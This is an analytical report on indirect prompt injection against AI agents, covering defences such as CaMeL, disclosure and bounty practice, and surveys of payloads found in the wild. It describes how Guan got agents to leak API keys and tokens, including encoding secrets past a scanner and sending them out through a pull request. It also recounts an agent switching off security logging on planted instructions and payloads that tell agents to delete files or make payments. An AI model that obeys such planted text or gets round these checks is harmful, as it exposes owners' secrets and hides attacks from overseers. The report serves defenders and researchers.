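In those tests, CaMeL blocked every attack with its checks on, while 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with them off, but the researchers describe a "utility collapse" in the tasks it completed with the checks on. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL completes tasks about as well as an unprotected agent on AgentDojo. Differences in the model and the strictness of the policy could explain some of the disagreement. *The LLMbda Calculus* also presents a rival system, Randori, which it says keeps almost perfect security without losing tasks, so an independent comparison of the two would help. For now, a company considering CaMeL should measure how many tasks it completes on the company's own requests with the policy switched on.

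The design also needs more computing power. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that an adaptation for agents that operate a computer used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and 6.57 times as many with an extra check on what the agent saw. Two attacks still worked, one with a fake cookie banner and one with altered pixels. A fixed plan to click a button does not protect the agent if the attacker controls what the button appears to be. Of the 41 defences surveyed in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), 33 also needed additional computing, and 18 of those relied heavily on another language model.

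### Is a general fix possible?

On 31 July 2026, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in the Schneier on Security post *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case", but that developers were getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader commented that the paper cited for the impossibility claim was about jailbreaks and did not prove anything about injected text. The reader accepted that it may always be possible to confuse models that take in a single stream of tokens, but thought other architectures could avoid the problem.

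The objection about scope is sound. In a jailbreak, the model has to judge the content of the user's request. In an indirect injection, the software can identify outside text by its source and restrict what that text can affect, without judging its content. A proof that no model can recognise every harmful request would not rule out this defence.

Two other proofs from 2026 do address prompt injection, and both have limits of their own. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers a wrapper *D* that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. Let *f*(*x*) measure how badly the model behaves on prompt *x*, and call *x* safe if *f*(*x*) is below a threshold τ. The proof assumes that *D* leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, so that a small change in the prompt produces only a small change in the result. Now take a series of safe prompts *x*₁, *x*₂, … that approach a prompt *z*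 exactly on the threshold. Since *D*(*x*ₙ) = *x*ₙ for each of them, continuity gives

*D*(*z*) = lim *D*(*x*ₙ) = lim *x*ₙ = *z*.

The wrapper therefore leaves *z* unchanged too. A prompt on the threshold does little harm, but the proof shows that, under further conditions, the wrapper also leaves a whole region of prompts unsafe. The result doesn't cover a classifier that rejects a suspicious email outright, because such a filter doesn't have to be continuous. It also doesn't cover a policy that blocks tool calls.

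*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) is closer to Schneier's claim. It argues that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data in the same way and has nothing to enforce a separation. Such a model can't reliably tell where a passage came from, outside text influences the calculation that determines its actions, and no finite amount of training covers every way of phrasing an attack. The paper compares the problem to buffer overflows, in which a program's input spills into memory it should not reach. Decades of partial protections reduced those attacks, but containing them eventually required programming languages that prevent the error. The proof doesn't rule out architectures that separate instructions from data. CaMeL enforces a separation outside the model, though its quarantined model can confuse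 the two as easily as any other.

Schneier's claim is therefore well supported for current language models on their own, but unproven for every system that might contain one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

A partial fix may be enough for a company. If each hostile email has a 0.2% chance of working, an assistant that receives one a month would be compromised about once in 42 years on average, and one that receives 500 a day about once a day. The first rate might be acceptable for an assistant that sorts newsletters. It would be harder to accept for one that can pay invoices, because a single successful attack could be expensive. A rule in ordinary code that blocks payments to any account number taken from an email would protect the company at either rate of attack, but someone would have to enter new suppliers by hand.

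## What happens after a researcher reports a flaw?

A company can add a rule like that only if it knows where its assistant is weak, and if it bought the assistant, it usually depends on the vendor to tell it. The normal procedure is coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor, the vendor fixes it, and they publish on an agreed date. A deadline discourages the vendor from delaying. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between researchers and vendors, normally allows 45.

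When the flaw is made public, the vendor issues an advisory that lists the affected versions and what customers should do. A CVE identifier gives the flaw a standard number, so companies can use scanning software to check their installed programs against the CVE catalogue. The CVE programme authorises several hundred organisations to assign these numbers. Many are vendors, so the company responsible for a flaw often decides whether it gets a number.

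AI software that customers install themselves already goes through this system. The Flowise flaw had an advisory, a CVE identifier and a patched version months before anyone detected an attack. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) counts 57 advisories for the workflow platform n8n, 22 for Claude Code and 15 for AutoGPT. A high count may reflect a vendor's openness as much as the quality of its software.

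### What a severity score leaves out

Advisories usually include a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, which is still in wide use, the score for a flaw that affects only one component is the sum of an impact term and an exploitability term, rounded up to one decimal place. Suppose that an outsider's email can make an assistant reveal confidential data but cannot alter or delete anything. The impact term is then 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The exploitability term is

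8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*,

where *V* is 0.85 for an attack over the internet and *P* is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account. *C* is 0.77 for an attack of low complexity and 0.44 for one of high complexity. *U* is 0.85 if no user has to do anything and 0.62 if someone does. With the higher values of *C* and *U*, the exploitability term is about 3.89 and the score is 7.5.

But the assistant reads the email only after the employee asks it a question. If the scorer counts that as user interaction, the score falls from 7.5 to 6.5. If the scorer also rates the attack as complex because the model follows the planted text only some of the time, the score falls to 5.3. Two reasonable people could therefore give the same flaw a 7.5 and a 5.3.

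The formula does not include an attack success rate. An injection that works 5% of the time can get the same score as one that works 95% of the time, although the attacker would have to send many more emails for the less reliable one to work. The score also depends on the customer's settings, as with Manifold's two scores for the forged click in Claude for Chrome. A vendor that publishes a score for an AI application should therefore publish the success rate and the assumed settings with it.

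### A pull-request title that exposed secrets

Many software projects on GitHub use GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically when something happens in the project. An outsider can trigger it by opening a pull request or filing an issue, which is a bug report or request. Some of these programs are now AI agents that read what the outsider wrote and run with the project's secrets, such as the API key used to bill the project for the model and a token that gives access to the project.

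In October 2025 the security engineer Aonan Guan reported a flaw in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic agent that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) explains that the software copied the pull request's title directly into Claude's prompt, did not restrict Claude's tools, and left secrets where those tools could read them. Guan wrote a title telling Claude to run a harmless command and present the result as a security finding, and the agent posted the result in a public comment.

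*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic then asked whether the method could reach anything more sensitive. Guan showed that it could extract Anthropic's API key and a GitHub token. An attacker could afterwards change the pull request's title to something like "fix typo", close the request and delete the agent's comment.

Guan then worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University on two other agents. One of them, Google's Gemini CLI Action, responds to issues using a prompt that includes the issue's title, body and comments. The researchers added a false section of "trusted content" after the genuine material, and the agent published its own Gemini key as a comment. The false section resembles the forged records that Choi and colleagues used, but it also contained instructions.

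GitHub's Copilot agent, which belongs to Microsoft, was harder to attack because GitHub had put three protections around the model. Guan got past each of them:

- GitHub removed secrets from the environment in which the agent ran commands, but other processes on the same machine still had them, and the agent could inspect those processes.
- A scanner looked for text in the usual format of a GitHub token, so encoding the tokens hid them.
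- A firewall blocked most outside addresses but had to allow GitHub itself, and the agent sent the secrets out in a pull request.

The last step is much like EchoLeak's use of Teams. The attack on GitHub's Copilot agent did need somebody in the project to assign the issue to the agent. That person would have seen only an innocent request, because the instructions were in a comment that GitHub's page does not display.

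SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Comments* reports that Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed the flaws and paid bounties for them.

| Agent | Company's response | Change | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Rated the flaw critical, at 9.4, but said the agent was not designed to withstand prompt injection | Blocked one command and expanded the security advice in its documentation | $100 |
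| Gemini CLI Action | Accepted the report | Added protective wording to the system prompt | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot agent | Closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and called the flaw an architectural limitation | Said it was exploring further restrictions | $500 |

GitHub had also said it could not reproduce the attack. It reopened the report after Guan extracted the filtering code from the product and used it to show that GitHub had intended to prevent this kind of leak.

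None of the repairs removed the combination that made the attacks possible. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent should still work in principle with a different payload, though he had not tried a full bypass since the repair. Google's agent kept the same tools, and protective wording did badly in the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues.

The score of 9.4 applies to exposed projects, and many projects are not exposed. By default, GitHub withholds secrets when a pull request comes from an outsider's own copy of the project, so the pull-request attack works only where the maintainers have chosen a configuration that supplies them. Guan says such projects exist but doesn't estimate how many. His evidence is a set of demonstrations, which do not show that anyone lost secrets this way. The weakness extends beyond the agents he tested. Microsoft's threat-intelligence team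 found that another Anthropic product, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could also expose a project's secrets when it processed untrusted content.

### Why these flaws got no number

None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier for Guan's findings, according to Lyons, who asked each of them for comment and received no reply.

A common reason for leaving out a CVE identifier is that the vendor hosts the product and can repair the flaw on its own servers, so customers have nothing to install. In June 2024, Microsoft began assigning identifiers to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. EchoLeak has one, although Microsoft repaired it without any help from customers. The notice is still useful because a company that knows when its assistant was vulnerable can search its records from that period for signs of theft.

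GitHub can make this argument for its Copilot agent, which runs on GitHub's own infrastructure. The argument is much weaker for Anthropic's and Google's agents, because a project chooses which version of an action to run and may pin it, keeping that version until a maintainer changes it. Guan told Lyons he was certain that some users had pinned a vulnerable version, and that without an advisory they "may never know they are vulnerable".

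Anthropic did add a warning to its documentation that the agent is not hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted pull requests. It also recommends a setting that requires a maintainer's approval before the agent runs on an outsider's contribution. This is good advice for someone installing the agent today, but a maintainer who installed it a year ago has little reason to reread the instructions. An advisory could trigger an automatic alert to that maintainer.

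A vendor may also deny that there is a vulnerability. GitHub called the exposure a known consequence of its design, and Google similarly told XM Cyber that Vertex AI was working as intended. On this view, a maintainer who lets Anthropic's agent read strangers' pull requests has misconfigured it. But an agent that checks proposed code for security flaws is most useful when the code comes from a stranger, and Anthropic rated the flaw critical and changed the software. If a vendor rates a flaw critical and changes its software in response, the flaw should have an advisory.

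Under CVE programme rules in force since August 2024, numbering authorities must not refuse an identifier solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. The authority, which may be the vendor itself, must still judge whether the behaviour is a vulnerability.

The catalogue is less suited to a weakness shared by many products. It generally gives separate numbers to flaws that developers can fix separately, so Guan's findings would need an entry for each product, and none would cover the next agent that reads strangers' text while it has access to secrets. CERT/CC has used a more flexible format, the vulnerability note, in which it can warn about a technique without naming a faulty version or promising a patch. In April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreak methods that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft.

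An ordinary advisory ends with the version customers should install, but no version of a current language model is immune to prompt injection. A numbering authority could avoid this problem by assigning the identifier to the application's excessive permissions. Guan recommends giving each agent a short list of permitted tools and only the secrets its task requires. A reviewing agent without the ability to run commands could not have read the keys, however badly the title misled it, so a vendor could remove that ability and close the entry. The vendor could also test the repair under realistic conditions. *GitInject* (2026) describes a framework that creates temporary GitHub projects and triggers real workflow runs in them, whereas earlier benchmarks only simulated an agent's tool calls.

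### One identifier in eight incidents

OWASP's *GenAI Exploit Round-up Report Q1 2026* covers 1 January to 11 April 2026 and lists eight incidents, only one of which reportedly had a CVE identifier. The incidents are too varied to show that vendors left seven flaws out of the CVE catalogue.

SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes three cases. In the first, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help them break into Mexican government agencies and expose about 150 GB of tax and voter data. A CVE identifier for the chatbots would have made no sense, because the attackers broke into the agencies' own systems. In the second, Unit 42 found that a default account in Vertex AI had too many permissions. The third was a breach at Mercor, a supplier of training data, and involved tampered copies of LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language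 models. Whether a tampered release should have its own CVE identifier is debatable, since the fault lies in one copy of the program and not in its design.

OWASP also selects the incidents and does not claim the list is complete. Its round-up for the second quarter of 2025 drew on online sources and direct reports, and combined actual attacks with research demonstrations. The share with a CVE identifier therefore depends on what the editors found interesting. A fairer measure would count only confirmed flaws in particular products and separate installed software from hosted services. The round-up does show that a security team that relies only on CVE entries will miss much of what OWASP considers important.

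Missing entries also distort other statistics. OWASP gave incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms a quarter of the weight in its 2026 list of leading risks, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Prompt injection ranked low in those records, probably partly because of vendors' silence. Guan's three findings had no CVE identifiers, so a count of CVE entries would have missed them, even though one had a severity score of 9.4.

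### Publishing a flaw that nobody can fully fix

An advisory lets customers find out whether they are exposed. Most maintainers had no chance to learn of Guan's attack until he published it in April 2026. If they had learned of it in November 2025, when Anthropic paid him, they could have restricted the agent, replaced their projects' keys and searched their logs for signs of an earlier theft. They would have needed the logs because the attacker could delete the visible comment.

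Publishing a flaw also informs attackers, which is the argument for silence. This risk shrinks for an ordinary bug as customers install the patch, but it may persist for a prompt injection, since a reader can reword a published payload to get past a narrow fix. Guan's pattern also probably works on agents whose developers have never heard of it. A vendor might reasonably delay publishing the details while it warns the makers of similar products.

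This justifies withholding the payload but not the warning. An advisory for Anthropic's agent could have warned that text in a pull request might expose the project's secrets, listed the affected versions and recommended the approval setting. An attacker would have learned little from that, because people have warned about planted text since 2022. Withholding the warning also protects customers only until the researcher discloses the flaw. When Guan published his method with a demonstration project, customers had no official notice to consult.

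Vendors should limit how many advisories they publish, because customers would soon ignore them if every wording that fooled a model had its own. An advisory is most useful when customers can do something about the flaw or when it may already have exposed their data.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, Constantin (2026) contrasts OWASP's growing concern about agents' permissions with this duty, which is "aimed elsewhere". A flaw that only a researcher has exploited, like Guan's, would not normally trigger the 24-hour warning.

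### What bounty programmes pay for

A bounty depends on what the programme covers as well as on the flaw's severity, so a flaw rated 9.4 can earn only $100. The main programmes cover different flaws, and they often revise their terms.

OpenAI opened its first bounty programme in April 2023 for ordinary security flaws. It excluded jailbreaks and other problems with the model's behaviour, reasoning that they are not separate bugs that a developer can fix directly. In March 2025 OpenAI raised the maximum payment for exceptional findings from $20,000 to $100,000. Google started a separate programme for AI products in October 2025, with a basic maximum of $20,000. The programme covered attacks that make an assistant take an unauthorised action or leak private data, including many indirect injections, but directed jailbreaks and complaints about harmful content to other channels. Microsoft's Copilot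 programme made a similar distinction with its test of direct impact.

Anthropic has also paid for jailbreaks. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000, and in 2025 up to $25,000, for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats its safeguards across a wide range of forbidden questions. Guan reported his flaw through a separate channel. 0DIN, which Mozilla launched in 2024, buys jailbreaks and injections that work on other companies' models, initially offering between $500 and $15,000. It also supplies a threat-intelligence feed.

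A researcher who finds an injection that steals email can therefore reasonably expect the product's vendor to consider the report, while one who finds a general jailbreak may do better to report it to 0DIN or a special programme. Reports are harder to resolve when the attack works but the vendor considers the design intentional. GitHub at first treated Guan's report this way, and he had to reverse-engineer the product's code to persuade the company otherwise. A researcher with less time or skill would probably have given up, and GitHub would have closed the report without discussing the flaw internally.

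Paying a bounty doesn't oblige a vendor to disclose the flaw. Programmes commonly ask researchers to keep a finding confidential until the vendor agrees to publication, and a vendor that regards the flaw as a permanent limitation has little reason to agree quickly. A fixed disclosure deadline in the programme's rules would prevent indefinite delay.

### How far the law protects a tester

Many bounty programmes include a safe harbour, a promise that the vendor will not take legal action against a researcher who follows the programme's rules. The promise binds only the vendor. If an attack on an email assistant reaches a customer's mailbox or another company's server, the vendor cannot give permission on behalf of that customer or company.

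In the United States, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors in May 2022 not to bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. It defined this as testing meant to improve security and carried out in a way that avoids harm. The policy does not change the law or prevent a company from suing. Researchers who study jailbreaks face a more immediate risk that the vendor's automatic systems will suspend their accounts. In March 2024, hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testing from lawsuits and suspensions.

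Testers can reduce the legal risk by attacking only accounts and projects they control, as Guan did when he demonstrated the Claude attack in a project created for the purpose. If a tester finds a flaw in the vendor's product while testing the email assistant, the tester should report it under the vendor's rules and make sure the contract allows the company to see the report too.

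## How much are these attacks used outside research?

Most of the flaws described so far are known because a researcher demonstrated them. There is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak maliciously, and OpenAI detected no abuse of the link that built an agent. Reports of real attacks do exist, but many of them show only that somebody wrote a payload. Each case can be graded by how far its evidence goes:

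- Payload: someone has put text in the open that would attack an AI application if one read it.
- Attempt: the text, or some other hostile input, has reached a real system.
- Compromise: the system did what the attacker wanted, and there are records to prove it.
- Measured harm: somebody has established what the victim lost.

For the email assistant, an instruction hidden on a web page is a payload, and it becomes an attempt when the assistant reads the page. A log of the assistant forwarding the employee's files would confirm a compromise. To measure the harm, the company would need to know which files the assistant sent and what damage the leak caused.

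### Payloads on public web pages

Google looked for payloads in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots, each covering 2 to 3 billion web pages. A program first picked out pages with known injection phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Gemini then classified each suspicious passage by its intent and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results. This filtering was necessary because most of the matching pages were articles about prompt injection.

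Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text telling an assistant to change its tone. Others were meant to make assistants add context to a summary, recommend the site's business or stay away from the site. One was meant to send them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number aimed at stealing data and several that told an assistant to delete the user's files. It considered the deletion attempts unlikely to work, and found no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

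The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives neither the number of malicious pages nor their share of the total, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also doesn't mention adjusting for the size of the snapshots. A snapshot of 3 billion pages would contain about 50% more payloads than one of 2 billion if payloads were equally common in both.

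Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, draws on the security firm's own monitoring data. It presents 12 cases and identifies 22 techniques for hiding or wording the injected text. The most common aim was to make an AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI moderation (9.5%). The harmful share is at least 23.7%, the sum of the last two, because fraud and data theft would add to it. The report doesn't give the total number of attacks on which these percentages are based.

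Unit 42 rates eight of the 12 cases as high or critical in severity. But it bases the ratings on the action requested in the text, since it has little information about which payloads work. A comment with instructions for an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if the author meant it as a joke.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) describes payloads that the security firm Forcepoint found on live websites by searching for phrases such as "If you are an LLM". Five of the ten would do harm if an agent obeyed them. They ask it to send a secret key, open an administrator's page, delete a directory, pay $5,000 through PayPal or make a donation. The other five, including one that its author labelled "AI funnies", would make an AI refuse to answer, promote the site or write something unwanted.

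Even some of the five harmful cases may not be serious attacks. The text with the request for a key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a security contest, so the page may be part of a puzzle. The PayPal payload is also one of Unit 42's cases, so adding the two lists together would count it twice.

| Survey | Where it looked | Published count | Harmful share |
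|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Common Crawl | None | Not given |
| Unit 42 | Its own monitoring data | 12 cases, and percentages without a total | At least 23.7%, by aim |
| Sewani | Live sites containing certain phrases | 10 payloads | 5 of 10, by what the text requests |

The surveys agree more on the facts than on what they mean. Google mostly found individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks, whereas Unit 42 and Sewani both describe the method as "actively weaponized". Google's reading fits the evidence better. Sewani describes every attack as ending with an agent taking a real action, but gives no evidence that any agent did. Sewani also treats wording shared between sites as a sign of organised tools, but people could just as easily have copied it from the many articles on the subject that contain the same phrases.

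At least one of the attacks Unit 42 found was clearly criminal. A scam page selling "military glasses", with a false discount and invented customer comments, contained 24 prompt injections meant to persuade an AI advertising reviewer that the page had already been approved. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed ad-checking agent.

### Attempts on particular targets

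People have also hidden instructions in documents they expected others to read with AI. Unit 42 mentions job applicants who hid "hire me" prompts in their CVs and researchers who tried to influence reviews of their papers. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes two similar cases in court filings.

Lawyers in Brazil put an instruction in a petition telling the court's AI system to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge the documents. The system flagged and blocked the instruction.

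In Connecticut, a man representing himself in *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group* hid white text in his filings instructing any AI reviewer to agree with him and to treat an earlier ruling as a mistake. He lost his electronic filing privileges when the text was discovered. The court said that it did not use AI to review filings, so the instructions would have reached an AI only if the other side's lawyers ran the documents through their own tool. Smith thinks an opposing solicitor is the most likely person to do that.

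Adrien Merveille, technical director for France at the security firm Check Point, described one attack to the French technology site Clubic. According to Merveille, a company was using AI agents to check its security logs for signs of attack. Web requests carry headers, some of which accept free text, and hackers used one to tell the agent to stop logging traffic from a certain address for ten minutes. The agent did so, the attack went unrecorded, and a final hidden message told the agent to resume logging.

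If this happened as described, it was a successful attack with serious consequences. The mechanism is plausible if the company let an agent that reads logs also switch logging off. But Merveille named no victim and gave no date or evidence, and Check Point sells protection against such attacks. The story is therefore a vendor's anecdote until someone produces the log entry containing the first instruction. That entry should have survived, because the agent had to read it before logging stopped.

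In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to use indirect prompt injection against AI agents. This suggests they expect to profit from the method, but it is even weaker evidence of actual attacks, since tools still in development have no victims yet.

Planted text appears to have led to one real compromise, of the open-source coding agent Cline. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan described how an attacker could use the title of a GitHub issue to take over the AI agent that sorted the project's issues, and then obtain the credentials for publishing new versions. Days later, somebody used stolen credentials to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which was downloaded about 4,000 times. Khan believes the intruder copied his method. The added code only installed another AI agent,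 OpenClaw, so the harm was probably small, but the intruder could have used the same access to deliver malware.

Direct injection has worked outside research. In 2022, strangers took over the recruitment startup's Twitter bot. Gilles Walbrou, technical director of the security firm DataDome, told Clubic that people have also got customer-service chatbots to write code for them. The harm in such cases is mostly embarrassment or a larger computing bill.

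### Attacks on exposed AI servers

There is much better evidence of attacks on the software around a model. Ray, a library for spreading AI work across many machines, accepts jobs through an interface that had no login by default. Anyscale, its developer, disputed that this was a vulnerability, because operators were supposed to run Ray only inside a closed network. But many operators left it open to the internet, so anyone could submit jobs for their servers to run.

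In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been doing this since at least September 2023, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. It found hundreds of compromised clusters. Attackers had used them to mine cryptocurrency, and the servers also exposed database passwords and keys for services such as OpenAI and Stripe. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in which attackers used compromised clusters to find and attack other Ray servers. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, though this figure counts possible targets rather than victims.

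Oligo estimated that the machines possibly compromised in the first campaign were worth almost $1 billion. That is a poor measure of actual losses, because an owner whose server mines cryptocurrency for a month loses computing time and electricity but keeps the server. ShadowRay is therefore strong evidence that attackers compromised machines and caused this kind of harm, but not of how much harm they caused.

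These attacks show that criminals will attack AI systems in large numbers when the attack is easy and the profit immediate. They do not show that prompt injection is common, because no model had to follow a planted instruction. There is more evidence of these attacks than of prompt injection partly because they leave clearer traces. A mining program runs visibly on the server, uses its processors and contacts outside machines, whereas an assistant tricked into forwarding a file has made a valid tool call under an employee's login.

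| Case | What the evidence establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal tools described by Underhill | Tools in development | Any use against a victim |
| Pages found in the three web surveys | Payload | An agent that obeyed |
| Connecticut filings | Payload | An AI system that read them |
| Brazilian petition | Attempt, which the court's system blocked | Any effect |
| Flowise servers in April 2026 | Attempt | Confirmed victims |
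| Agent told to stop logging | An unconfirmed claim of compromise | A name, a date or a log |
| Recruitment startup's Twitter bot | Compromise | Harm beyond embarrassment |
| Cline | Compromise | Proof that the intruder used an injection |
| ShadowRay | Compromise of hundreds of clusters | A measurement of victims' losses |

### Why prompt injection still tops the OWASP list

OWASP presents its 2026 list as grounded in real-world incidents, yet prompt injection, which it ranks first, has few of them on record. The explanation is partly arithmetic, because incidents had only a quarter of the weight and practitioners' votes had the rest. Suppose OWASP scored each risk from 0 to 10 for votes, *V*, and for incidents, *I*, and took a simple weighted average:

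score = 0.75*V* + 0.25*I*.

A risk with the maximum vote and no incidents would score 7.5, while one with a vote of 6 and the maximum for incidents would score 7.0. First place therefore reflects what practitioners worry about, and a risk could rank first even if nobody had ever recorded an attack.

OWASP attributes the low count to successful defence, which it calls a "defense effect", according to the security company Invicti. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec project, also told ReversingLabs that it is a sign that defences are working.

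If defences explain the low count of successful attacks, security teams should have records of many blocked ones. The Brazilian petition is one example, but the low count alone doesn't show whether defences stopped many attacks or nobody tried. The explanation also fits poorly with the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, in which most of the defences failed against attackers who prepared for them. Defences probably do stop crude attempts like those on the web, but they are a less convincing explanation for the scarcity of skilled attacks.

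Some injections may also be recorded under another category. Coker reports that votes and incidents matched closely for sensitive information disclosure, an outcome that prompt injection can cause. If a planted email made an assistant leak customer records, and the public entry recorded only the leak, a classifier would have no basis for counting it as an injection.

By contrast, misinformation ranked fairly low in the practitioners' vote but appeared often in the incident data. Misinformation can occur without an attacker, and the person who receives a false answer can often notice the mistake and complain. A database built from public records will therefore contain more of these failures than unnoticed thefts.

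### Few attacks, poor detection or little reporting

The surveys suggest that serious attacks have been rare, at least on the public web. Google could read every page in the archive, and the advanced methods that researchers had already published were largely absent. Attackers also had little reason to use injections, since a criminal who wants a password can still send an ordinary phishing email. Google points out that injections used to seem exotic and difficult, and that a compromised AI system often could not carry out a malicious action reliably. It expects attacks to increase as agents become more capable and criminals automate their own work.

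But these surveys can't establish how rare attacks are elsewhere. Common Crawl does not include private mailboxes, company documents or most social media. Searches for familiar phrases also miss more careful attacks, so they are best at finding the attackers least likely to succeed. For example, the EchoLeak email never mentioned AI, and the forged records in agent data injection need not contain an instruction.

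Poor detection is a strong explanation for the lack of evidence of attacks through email and internal documents. The employee sees a normal answer, the mail server receives a permitted request, and an attacker can have the assistant delete the message that started the attack. A company that finds its data for sale months later may have no record of what the model read on the day of the attack, and may blame a stolen password.

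The count also leaves out attacks that victims notice but don't report. The court cases became known because courts work largely in public. A company that found the same white text in a supplier's invoice would have little reason to announce it. Some of the databases that OWASP used also omit flaws without CVE identifiers. Nobody has measured what fraction of successful injections victims notice, or what fraction of those become public, but if both were one in ten, 20 recorded cases would represent 2,000 real ones.

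Attacks placed on web pages are probably as rare as they seem. The lack of evidence from private channels is a weaker sign that attacks are rare there, because few companies could detect a quiet theft and fewer would publish it. Frequent, very costly attacks would be harder to hide, since extortion demands, lawsuits and stolen files tend to become public. But small thefts through assistants could be happening without anyone knowing. A company can rule them out for its own assistant only if it keeps the full input and every tool call from each session and knows what to search for.

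## What does a threat-intelligence feed on AI attacks contain, and what can it catch?

A company that keeps full logs of its AI assistant's sessions can search them only for attacks it knows how to recognise. Security teams get much of this knowledge from threat-intelligence feeds, which provide regularly updated, machine-readable data on attacks and attackers. These feeds have long covered malware and phishing, and a few now cover attacks on AI systems, which often leave none of the usual traces.

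### Hashes, addresses and expiry dates

The basic entry in an ordinary feed is an indicator, an observable sign of an attack that software can search for, such as the address of an attacker's server. Many feeds also describe attackers' methods, because a method usually stays in use longer than any one server. According to CraftedSignal's *About this feed*, each entry in the company's feed links a threat to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, and lists the affected products, severity scores and number of indicators.

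Two standards from the industry body OASIS let different products exchange this information. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is the format of the entries, and TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is the protocol that a subscriber's software uses to fetch them. Suppose a security firm finds a model file that installs malware when someone loads it. Its STIX entry might include these fields:

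| Field | Invented example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | The file's hash | Gives the subscriber's software something to search for |
| Valid from, valid until | 1 October 2026, 1 April 2027 | Limits how long subscribers act on the entry |
| Confidence | 85 out of 100 | Shows how sure the firm is |
| Relationship | Indicates a named malware family | Links the file to what is known about the attacker |
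| Marking | Subscribers only | Restricts who may see the entry |

The expiry date matters most for addresses, because an attacker may abandon a server after a month and a harmless business may then rent the same address. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Indicator SDO* shows how one vendor's software converts the two dates into the estimated start and end of the threat.

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists the hashes of four malicious files from two collections on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A company can compare every model file it downloads with such a list, and a match almost certainly means the files are identical. But changing a single byte produces a different hash, so an attacker can easily make a copy that doesn't match.

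Krawczyk and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange suggest similarity hashes as a partial remedy. These give similar files similar codes, so two codes that differ in only a few positions suggest that one file is an altered copy of the other. Malware analysts already use this method, but the paper is a review and does not test it on models.

### The same attack in other words

A planted instruction is much easier to vary than a program, because it doesn't have to run on a computer. If an attacker could write each of ten words or phrases in a sentence in five ways, the sentence would have 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, versions. The attacker could also translate the instruction or spread it over several paragraphs.

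A STIX pattern can contain the text of a prompt injection, but dogesec, a threat-intelligence company, points out that it matches only that exact text. The pattern also can't take account of what the application can do or who made the request.

EchoLeak shows that an ordinary feed might catch little. The email contained no malicious file, and the employee's browser connected to Microsoft rather than directly to the attacker's server. A feed could have listed the sender's address after the first attack, but the next attacker would have used a different one.

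### The 0DIN feed, field by field

Mozilla's 0DIN sells a feed of the attacks that researchers report to its bounty programme. 0DIN describes the contents as follows.

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Verified report | A title, an identifier, a severity from low to severe and the publication status |
| Affected models | The models and vendors to which the finding applies |
| Taxonomy | A category, strategy and technique from 0DIN's own classification of jailbreaks |
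| Sample prompts and responses | The text of the attack and the model's answer |
| Test results | How reliably the attack works, how the temperature setting affects it, and a score for each model |
| Impact | A social-impact score from 1 to 10 and a rating for nude imagery |
| Signature | A detection rule that combines keywords, semantic matching and a model's judgement |
| Scanner probe | For some reports, an automated test that repeats the attack on the subscriber's own system |

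The test results are the most useful addition to an ordinary feed, because an attack that works on one model may fail on another. But they apply to bare models, not to a finished product with its own filters and permissions.

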